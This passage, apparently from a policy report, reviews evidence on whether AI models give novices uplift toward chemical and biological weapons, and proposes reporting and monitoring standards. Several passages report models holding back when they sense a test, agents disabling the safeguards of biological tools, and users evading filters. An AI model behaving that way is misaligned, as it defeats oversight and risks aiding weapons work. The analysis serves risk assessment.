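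Anthropic had some evidence from trials with people as well as from written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, novices with a model did notably better on tasks about acquiring bioweapons. It adds that uplift studies from this period were extremely small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

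The December 2024 review and the companies' 2025 decisions addressed different questions, so they conflict less directly than they seem to. Peppin and colleagues asked whether the evidence showed an increase in risk, while the companies asked whether it ruled one out. When evidence is thin, the answer to both questions can be no. An assessment that cites the 2025 safeguards as proof that models help novices make weapons therefore misreads them.

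### Laboratory trials

Written plans leave out the hardest part, which is doing the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory on a routine three-day task, making harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

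After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the two groups even harder to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say only that its results are consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory was more confident in its summary, which said the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

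Active Site, a research nonprofit, then ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety filters off.

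The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with a model did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no model (6.6%). The group with models did better on some lesser measures. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to order for one of the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful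 than any single model.

Zhang and colleagues tested largely the same models by giving 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so even participants with models got most of the answers wrong.

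Two later trials tested planning again. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, reports on an Amazon study in which 527 people with limited relevant education wrote attack plans, some with the help of an unreleased model. Uplift counted as "material" only if access to the model improved some aspect of the plans by at least 10% of the scoring range, and the gain was statistically significant both for people who wrote a plan from scratch and for people who revised an existing one. The model exceeded this threshold only for radiological weapons. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded it in a repeat test.

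In a trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. Novices wrote plans with the help of one model or the other, and the difference in results was not statistically significant. The comparison helps in deciding whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger. But if both models helped novices a great deal, there would still be no difference between them.

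| Published | Study | Models and release dates | Design and participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models available in summer 2023 | Attack plans; 45 people in 15 teams | 0.22 points lower out of 9 with a model (p = 0.64) |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Written tasks; 50 experts and 50 students | 0.88 points higher out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant |
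| December 2024 | Peppin and colleagues | Newest in the listed exercises: Claude 3 (March 2024) | Review of earlier studies | No immediate risk from current models |
| May to August 2025 | Decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), ChatGPT Agent (July), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | Developers' own assessments | Extra safeguards, without definitive proof of risk |
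| December 2025 | Romero-Severson and colleagues | o1 (preview September 2024, full release December 2024) | Laboratory task; 10 novices | First attempt: 3 of 5 succeeded with o1, 1 of 5 without; too small to test |
| February 2026 | Hong and colleagues | Mainly o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 (March to May 2025); GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) near the end | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks; 153 novices | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
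| February 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Mainly o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 (February to May 2025) | Problems on a computer; 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| July 2026 | Gupta and colleagues | One unnamed model, before release | Attack plans; 527 people with limited relevant education | No material uplift for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; material uplift for radiological |
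| November 2026 | Reflection | Beam, before its 2026 launch, against Kimi K3 | Plans; a small group of novices | Not significant |

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best laboratory evidence, but by December 2026 its newest models were 16 months old, and developers had made risk decisions about several of their successors.

### Why a small trial can miss a real effect

When a trial finds no statistically significant difference, the model may have made no difference, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps tell these apart because it shows which effects are compatible with the data.

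In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. If one more person with a model had succeeded and one fewer without, the group with models would have had the higher success rate. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with any effect from cutting a beginner's chance of success by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

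Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed, and recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

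A short calculation shows how much such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose that before the trial, a reader thought it equally likely that models double the odds of success and that they have no effect. If models double the odds, the chance of a non-significant result is 64%. If they have no effect, it is about 95%. After seeing a non-significant result, the reader should put the probability of a doubling at:

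0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

That is only a little below the original 50%. If the two possibilities are a tripling and no effect, the probability of a tripling falls from 50% to about 22%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect on beginners, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The other trials were even less able to detect an effect. The published scores of RAND's 12 main teams imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of access to a model, compared with an average score of 3.5 for teams with only the internet. The teams also differed in skill, which Mouton and colleagues thought mattered more than access to a model. If o1 really raised the chance of success from 20% to 60%, as the first attempts in the Los Alamos pilot suggest, a trial with five people in each group would find a significant difference only about 14%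 of the time.

Encouraging results from small trials need the same caution. If o1 had made no difference, random assignment would still have given the o1 group a lead at least as large as the one seen at Los Alamos about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues think formal significance tests make little sense for studies like theirs, and recommend recording in detail where people get stuck and what helps them continue.

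Researchers can also learn more from a trial by counting partial progress. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the true effect was positive at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. Still, the trial points towards a modest benefit, so "no significant effect" summarises it poorly.

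OpenAI also pointed out in 2024 that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, but in a warning system for weapons risk, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

### What caused the changes of view

The main reason for the shift from reassurance in 2024 to precaution in 2025 was that models had become more capable. GPT-4 gave its users a small and uncertain advantage on written tasks, and two years later o3 was beating specialists. But none of the later trials in the table repeats an earlier one with a newer model, so together they do not show whether newer models help beginners more.

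RAND and OpenAI reached different conclusions in January 2024 partly because of differences in elicitation. One of the models in RAND's study refused so many questions that teams went back to searching the internet, whereas OpenAI gave its experts a version of its model that answered. OpenAI listed this as one possible reason for its different conclusion, along with its larger sample and different tasks.

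Better elicitation could also change the findings again. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best work. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph to one. People may get better at using models. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, software that lets a model plan and use other tools can also lead it to give help it would otherwise refuse.

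Weak study design explains the earliest reversal. The alarming conclusion of 2023 came from an exercise without a control group, and it became much less convincing once RAND ran an exercise with one. But RAND's exercise had only 12 teams, too few to support a general claim that models do not increase the risk.

The two findings of February 2026 differ mainly because Zhang and colleagues measured whether novices could solve problems on a computer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they could carry out physical procedures. Both teams used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models cannot explain why one found a fourfold gain and the other found none on its main measure. An assessment that quotes only one of the two findings will mislead its readers.

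The laboratory result surprised many specialists. Before it came out, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. METR, where one of the trial's authors works, says that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. However, part of the forecasting error came from misjudging the tasks rather than the usefulness of the models, since even without AI, beginners did only about half as well as predicted.

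### Whether materials and practical skill keep the risk low

Some experts argue that better models will not change the risk much, because information was never the main obstacle. Peppin and colleagues make this case, citing estimates that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. OpenAI's 2024 study partly supports this argument. Its researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information was already online, and reasoned that since bioterrorism is still rare, something else must be holding attackers back. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 biological attacks among more than 200,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero.

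The laboratory trial also fits this view. Its participants had a stocked laboratory, eight weeks and some of the best models of the time, but about 95% of them did not complete the core tasks.

Those who disagree can point to the same trial, in which beginners evidently learned some practical skill from a screen. Specialists had expected beginners to find growing human cells difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. It was also the task on which models seemed to help most. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with a model and 63% without. The difference was statistically significant, but it was only one of several that the researchers tested.

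The barrier may also weaken as laboratories become more automated. Teran describes a project in which GPT-5 designed and carried out 36,000 experiments through an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Teran expects that within two to five years, systems will design experiments, run them and learn from the results in a continuous cycle, which could remove the need for a skilled person at the bench. For now, such laboratories can automate particular procedures but cannot handle the range of a human researcher's work. In a separate project, OpenAI reported that an AI system had made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient, but human scientists still had to set up and run the procedure.

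The disagreement also depends on who the attacker is. Lack of practical skill is a serious obstacle for a beginner but much less of one for a biologist who already works in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that the size of any uplift may depend on the user's existing expertise, and that experts in neighbouring fields might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. None of the laboratory trials in the table included such people. METR considers studies of expert teams essential but substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

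On the evidence so far, lack of practical skill was a real barrier for beginners using the models of mid-2025. Researchers have not tested whether it will keep the risk low whatever a model can do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and everything in it, so their trial cannot show how hard equipment and materials are to obtain. The argument that materials are a barrier depends instead on historical experience and on controls over who can buy them. If those controls weakened, the argument would too, even if AI made no further progress.

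### The chemical evidence

Nearly all of these studies concern biology. Among the trials in the table, only the one by Gupta and colleagues included chemical weapons. In that part, 137 people who had taken at least one chemistry course but had not finished a chemistry degree wrote plans with or without the model.

Access to the model did not significantly improve the scientific side of participants' plans. It did help people revising an existing plan with the operational side, such as avoiding detection, and the gain came close to the threshold for material uplift. Two other results were more worrying for chemistry than for biology. Experts judged the model's instruction to be expert-level for 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones. They put the average chance that a chemical plan would cause mass casualties at 11%, above the threshold that Gupta and colleagues had set from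 the record of past attacks. The average for biological plans was 2.6%, below the separate threshold for biology.

These percentages reflect experts' opinions of written plans, and nobody can safely check whether the experts are right. They also cover only one unnamed model, before its developer added safeguards. Company documents do little to make up for these limits, since a review cited in the same study found that no developer's model report met a proposed standard for describing chemical and biological tests.

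Assessors can't use findings from biology to fill the gap in evidence on chemical weapons, because the obstacles are different and Gupta and colleagues found that the same model performed differently in each of the four weapons categories. None of the laboratory trials in the table involved chemical work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* mentions chemical synthesis as one way to extend its method. Until someone runs such a trial, a claim that AI does or does not help beginners with the practical side of chemical weapons will have much less evidence behind it than the same claim about biology.

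## Stating the date, models and limits of each conclusion

Authors cannot keep a published assessment current, but they can help later readers work out which of its conclusions still hold. For each main conclusion, readers need to know the last day the evidence covers, which models the researchers tested, what the tests involved, and what would show that the conclusion no longer holds. The authors already know the first three, so writing them down takes little effort. The fourth takes more thought, and developers often leave it out.

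### The coverage date

The coverage date should appear on the cover and in the summary, alongside the publication date. Authors often finish searching the literature, testing models and interviewing experts at different times. If they finish these in June, August and September respectively, a coverage date of September would make the literature search look three months more recent than it was. Authors who want to give a single date should choose the earliest. Some organisations also limit how old the coverage date can be, and Anthropic's limit for its own risk reports is 30 days.

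People tend to drop the date when they summarise someone else's finding. Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in the title of their laboratory trial, so anyone who cites it by title repeats the date. Old copies of a report also stay in circulation after a new edition comes out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, therefore includes a line on where to find the current authoritative version.

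### Model versions, elicitation and safeguards

Authors should give the developer's exact identifier for each model they tested, along with the settings, because OpenAI, for example, has offered many models under the name "ChatGPT". Even one setting may affect the result. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded several models' answers to a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 scored 75% at its "high" reasoning setting and 85% at its "max" setting. The difference could be chance, since there was only one answer per setting, but a reader who saw only one score would not know that the model had scored differently at another setting.

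Small losses from weak elicitation can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example with nine settings, such as reasoning effort, tools and prompts. If each setting let the model show 95% of its ability, and the effects were independent, the test would capture 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of what the model could do. At 90% per setting, it would capture only 39%. These figures are only illustrative, because in practice settings interact, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

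Authors should also state which safeguards were active. SecureBio tests models both with and without safeguards, and discloses which versions it had and when. Safeguards can be erratic. According to bede.im, Claude Opus refused basic questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. A claim that a model refuses dangerous requests should therefore include the date and the number of attempts.

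VERSIO-AI, the checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose, covers most of this information in 13 items.

| Part of the checklist | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Identifying the model | 1. Exact version; 2. provider and means of access; 3. dates of access or testing |
| Context | 4. Why they chose this model from the developer's range; 5. whether the claim is about the frontier, products in ordinary use or only this class of model; 6. what they compared it with |
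| Settings | 7. Whether reasoning mode was on; 8. reasoning effort; 9. tools and search; 10. supporting software; 11. prompting |
| Evaluation | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. whether the conclusions match the evidence |

About half of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" from tests of one product, a habit that item 5 is meant to correct. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits item 1, 5 or 7, and estimate that reporting all three takes about two sentences. But in the checklist's separate specification, the essential items are the version and the test date (items 1 and 3). Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two rules.

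The test date should be essential for judging whether a finding is still current. A reader can use the exact model version to look up when the model came out, but not to find out which filters were running on the day of the test or which stronger models were available by then.

VERSIO-AI is a checklist for tests of AI in fields such as medicine, law and education. None of its 13 items specifically covers safeguards or what would overturn a conclusion, so an assessment of weapons risk needs more than this checklist.

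### Limiting the claim to what researchers tested

The next step is to describe the task. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a good example from OpenAI's report on its own model. OpenAI calls a test of laboratory automation "exploratory" and specifies that GPT-6.2 Astra worked "in simulation" on three "benign proxy organisms". Given that description, nobody should take the result as evidence about what the model could do with real equipment or a dangerous organism.

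Assessments should describe participants with the same care. The two trials of February 2026 both studied "novices", but half of the people in the laboratory trial came from biological fields. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, 47 of the 57 participants had a background in science or technology and could program in Python. Most of those 47 completed only one task each. Neither group resembles the general public, which readers can't tell from the word "novices" alone.

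These limits also apply to alarming findings. A high score on written questions does not justify the claim that "AI outperforms virologists".

### What would overturn the conclusion

A failure condition is an event, stated in advance, that would mean a conclusion no longer holds. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to state such conditions. The chapter is part of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model covered by the Act's systemic-risk rules.

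Measure 7.2 of the chapter sets out what this report has to say about the decision to release the model:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which this justification would no longer hold;
- how the company reached its decision, including any part that outsiders played.

Suppose a company argues that a model is acceptable because its filters block dangerous requests and because beginners lack laboratory skills. The foreseeable conditions that would undermine this argument include a reliable way around the filters and a trial in which beginners succeeded with the model's help. Under Measure 7.6, a condition that comes true is grounds for updating the report. The AI Office can let a company submit its full report up to 15 working days late, but the company must then send an interim report containing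 the information required by Measure 7.2.

The measure does not specify how precise the conditions must be, so a company might write "a significant increase in capability", which nobody could check. The public may also see only a summary of the report, which goes to the AI Office. A published assessment can avoid both problems by stating conditions that outsiders can check.

### The STREAM standard

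McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests of new models. It has 28 criteria, which they revised after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups:

- which threat the test relates to;
- how its authors built and graded it;
- which model version, safeguards and elicitation they used;
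- how the model performed;
- how people or other models performed on the same test;
- what the developer concluded.

A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for the complete version. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for it in public.

STREAM scores how well a test is reported, so a thorough account of a badly designed test can still get full marks. It covers only question sets and similar tests. McCaslin and colleagues offer some preliminary guidance on uplift trials but warn that the standard is not sufficient for them.

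Several of the criteria especially help later readers. If the developer tested an earlier version of the model than it released, it should estimate the difference in ability. Ideally, it should test the model both with and without safeguards. Removing safeguards does not always raise scores. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version of o1 with safeguards scored higher. The developer should also predict how much improved elicitation could raise the model's performance over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if it plans to let anyone download the model.

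Another criterion is that developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they decided this before testing. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented developer that tells British and American government testers in advance what would move its model into a higher risk category. At least three of five conditions would have to be met, including that the model beats the average expert on two or more tests and that it gives novices an uplift of at least 30 percentage points.

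A threshold of 30 percentage points, as in the example, could miss a dangerous change when very few beginners can do a task unaided. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. If models had tripled that rate to about 20%, the gain would have been only 13 percentage points. Developers who copy this approach could detect such a change sooner with a condition based on the ratio between the two groups.

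### How three developers' reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met by at least one. Individual tests were reported much less fully. The best-reported test in each report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind.

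None of the three reports met the other seven criteria, which include an example question, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would have overturned the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain what combination of results would have changed its overall judgement. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation details because they could help attackers or competitors. They also accept that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than follow a fixed rule, and suggest publishing indicative conditions that can be revised.

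A failure condition based on a test has to specify the test's format. OpenAI reported that its models o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. In OpenAI's version, each question had one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If an assessment from early 2025 had said that its conclusion would lapse once a model beat o1 on this test, the release of o3 would have met the condition in SecureBio's format but not in OpenAI's.

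Reed and colleagues chose three companies that published more detail than most, so reporting across the industry was probably worse. They had also helped to write the STREAM standard, although they sent their findings to the companies for comment. All three reports came out before STREAM and were about a year and a half old by December 2026. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, so the results may not describe current practice.

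### Which claims go out of date fastest

An assessment usually combines several kinds of claims, which go out of date at different speeds. The lifespans in the table are rough estimates.

| Subject of the claim | Example | Likely lifespan | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | "The model refuses dangerous requests" | Days to months | A changed filter, a new way round it, or a filter that someone leaves off |
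| Model capabilities | "No model can reliably troubleshoot this procedure" | Weeks to months; much longer for a claim that models can do something | A new model, or better tools and prompts for an old one |
| Availability of open models | "Only closed models have this ability" | Months | The release of a comparable open model, which the developer cannot take back |
| Materials and equipment | "Beginners would struggle to obtain the equipment" | Years | New suppliers, weaker checks on buyers, or automated laboratories for hire |
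| Intentions of attackers | "Few groups want to use these weapons" | Unpredictable; possibly decades | A new group, a war or a successful attack |

Claims about open models need particular attention because they affect claims about safeguards. A company's filters do not protect against a model that people can download and run themselves. In the comparison on bede.im, two open models scored 85%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75% and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. This shows that a refusal by one company's model may not keep the information from anyone, but the comparison used one harmless question and one grader, so it does not establish that open models have caught up in general.

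Physical barriers change more slowly. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that someone still has to make and test any biological design an AI model produces. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, agrees that laboratories, equipment and trained staff still matter, but thinks these barriers are weakening. Claims about attackers' intentions are the hardest to assign a date to, because much of the evidence is secret and a single group can change the assessment.

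Authors should also explain how their overall judgement depends on these claims. If they rate a risk as low because models are weak and because materials are hard to obtain, the rating may still hold when a stronger model appears, since the materials will still be hard to obtain. A rating based only on filters could become wrong within days. Later readers can tell these cases apart only if the authors state which of their reasons would be enough on its own.

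### Rewriting one claim in four steps

Sentences like "AI does not help novices make weapons" appear in summaries. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the strongest evidence for this claim, but the claim needs four changes before the trial supports it.

1. **Add the date.** "As of August 2025, AI did not help novices make weapons."
2. **Name the models and settings.** "As of August 2025, the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters off, did not help novices make weapons."
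3. **Limit the claim to what the researchers tested.** "Between June and August 2025, access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters off, did not measurably increase the share of novices who completed three laboratory tasks related to building a virus. The share was 5.2% with models and 6.6% with the internet alone. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling."
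4. **Add the failure conditions.** "Do not apply this finding to newer models if they give reliable advice on the steps that the 2025 models often got wrong, or if a similar trial finds a clear benefit."

The third step changes the meaning most. It removes "weapons" because nobody in the trial tried to make one, and "did not help" because the models may have helped with part of the work. People with access to the models succeeded in growing human cells about six days sooner on average. A full assessment would list the exact model versions in an annex.

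By December 2026, the first failure condition had at least partly come true. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. The mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, and models' advice had become more accurate by 2026. Even with better advice, beginners might still be unable to do the work. The original finding remains true of the 2025 models, but officials should not rely on it for current ones.

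The analysis also shows why authors should explain the cause of a result if they can. An assessor who blamed the beginners' failure entirely on a lack of hands-on skill would have expected the finding to hold for years. But if wrong advice was part of the cause, the finding could go out of date as soon as the advice improved. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn more generally in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on laboratory inexperience to prevent misuse.

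### Whether officials can use a qualified conclusion

One objection is that nobody can make policy from a sentence like the one in step 3. A minister has a few minutes to read a briefing, and its writer will probably cut the qualifications and restore the original claim. Heavy qualification can also protect authors rather than inform readers, because a conclusion with enough exceptions can never be wrong.

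This is a good argument against vague hedging, but dates and failure conditions work differently. Words such as "may" and "could" make a conclusion harder to prove wrong, whereas a date and a failure condition make it easier. They can also be short. The summary for the minister might read:

"Even with the best AI models of August 2025, about 95% of beginners could not complete the key laboratory tasks in eight weeks. This conclusion should be considered out of date once newer models give reliable advice on those tasks."

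The first sentence is firm, and later models cannot make it false. From the second, the minister can tell when to stop relying on the first. The examples in STREAM combine the two in the same way. The invented developer plainly states that its model belongs in the medium-risk category, says which protections follow, and separately lists what would have put the model in a higher category.

The objection is partly right, because a long list of conditions would be as hard to use as a long list of caveats. Two or three conditions for each main conclusion are probably enough, as long as outsiders can check them. An assessment should also state what officials should assume once a condition is met, for example that newer models help beginners until a trial shows otherwise. Where the evidence does not support any firm conclusion, as with practical help for chemical weapons, it is more useful to tell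 officials that nobody has published a relevant laboratory trial than to give them a qualified guess.

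## Tracking and forecasting capabilities between editions

A failure condition is useful only if someone notices when it is met. Between editions, assessors can watch benchmark scores, repeated tests by government institutes, horizon scans, indexes of biological design tools, and developers' reports of misuse. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Source | What it can detect | Delay | How it can mislead |
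|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tracking | A jump in ability; open models catching up | Days to weeks after a release | High scores may not mean practical help, and a general index may reveal little about biology |
| Repeated government tests | Change on the same tests, including private ones | Often none for the testers; months for the public | Models may recognise a test, and governments may not publish |
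| Horizon scans | Developments that nobody has a test for | About six months between scans | Experts may not know about the newest models |
| Indexes of biological design tools | Specialised tools that are both risky and easy to get | Months to years between editions | They rate tools one at a time |
| Misuse reports | What people try to do, and how they get round safeguards | Weeks to months | They cover only what one company detects and discloses |

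### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are the quickest of these signals. Epoch AI lists more than 50 models released between January and July 2026, and only four set a new record on its Capabilities Index. An assessor who follows the index can therefore give most releases less attention. For example, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, released in July, scored 161, below the 162 that GPT-5.5 Pro scored in April.

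The index can also show when open models catch up. GPT-5, which OpenAI released with extra safeguards in August 2025, scores 150. Eleven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open model Kimi K3, which scores 157. Any 2025 assessment that relied on OpenAI's filters to prevent misuse of this level of ability should be reviewed. The review would still need to include biology tests of Kimi K3, because the index measures general ability. Small differences in score also mean little, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165.

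Biology tests measure the risk more directly, but their results can conflict. In 2025, o3 beat most expert virologists on one test. In 2026, OpenAI reported that a newer model, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 43.8% on a different test, on laboratory protocols, compared with 54% for experts. Someone who followed only the protocol test would have thought that models were still behind experts.

High scores can also overstate how useful a model is in practice. In a study included in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a standard programming test. Tests also become less informative as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities AI companies use in their own research were growing quickly and getting harder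 to measure.

### Repeated tests by governments

A government institute can give each new model the same private test, so a change in the score is more likely to come from the model than from the questions. The UK AI Security Institute does this and publishes the combined results in its trends reports. In 2025 it found that models had surpassed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

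An institute with early access has its results before a model is released. Everyone else has to wait for the institute to publish them, which it may never do, as happened with the American testing body in 2026. A trends report also combines results from many models, which helps show the overall direction but is less useful to an official who needs to know about one product.

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. METR researchers examined 19 tests of models' alignment and 36 tests of their capabilities, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. If a model holds back when it suspects a test, its score will understate its ability. Rising scores in a trends report are therefore stronger evidence that capabilities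 have grown than flat scores are that they have not.

### Horizon scans and tool indexes

Horizon scans can pick up developments that no benchmark covers, such as a new kind of automated laboratory. But they depend on what the experts have seen and how they interpret it. In NTI's spring 2026 scan, experts described the period as one of refinement, although it included the open-source release of a protein-design tool about ten times as fast as its predecessor.

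The main reference for specialised tools is the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, which Webster and colleagues published in September 2025 for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its ratings help assessors decide which of several hundred tools deserve attention. They also produce findings that a chatbot benchmark would not, such as the share of high-risk tools that anyone can download.

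An index can go out of date even if the tools in it do not change. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, explains that AI agents can make existing tools easier to use. Many biological tools are hard to use because a person has to choose the right one, prepare the data, write some code and interpret the output. An agent can help with all of these steps, so many more people may now be able to use a tool that only specialists could operate last year. The Forum cites a RAND study from June 2026 in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

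Restrictions on access may also offer less protection than they used to. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may become able to rebuild parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software. It also cites experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable a tool's built-in safeguards. Anyone who relies on an index should therefore recheck its ratings when general-purpose agents improve, as well as when new biological tools come out.

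### What developers see on their own platforms

Developers can test what a model could do for someone, and they can also see what people ask it to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said it knew of no other company that had published evidence of this kind. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

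| What the users were doing | What happened with the safeguards |
|---|---|
| A platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. One request was for a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, at a military institute. | Filters blocked the request. The platform sent questions that Claude would refuse to other models. After a ban in May, its operator was back within days. |
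| A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. | Filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. |
| A customer of an account reseller wanted a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. | The filters did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. |
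| A researcher in a state-supported programme built a database of venom components and a system for designing new ones. | The work went largely unblocked, because the filters were designed to keep novices from making known weapons. |
| A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme, and told Claude to keep its progress reports vague. | The work went largely unblocked, for the same reason. |

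Misuse reports can be much more up to date than published studies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and described misuse of the model less than seven weeks later. The typical study is published nearly 16 months after the release of the model it covers.

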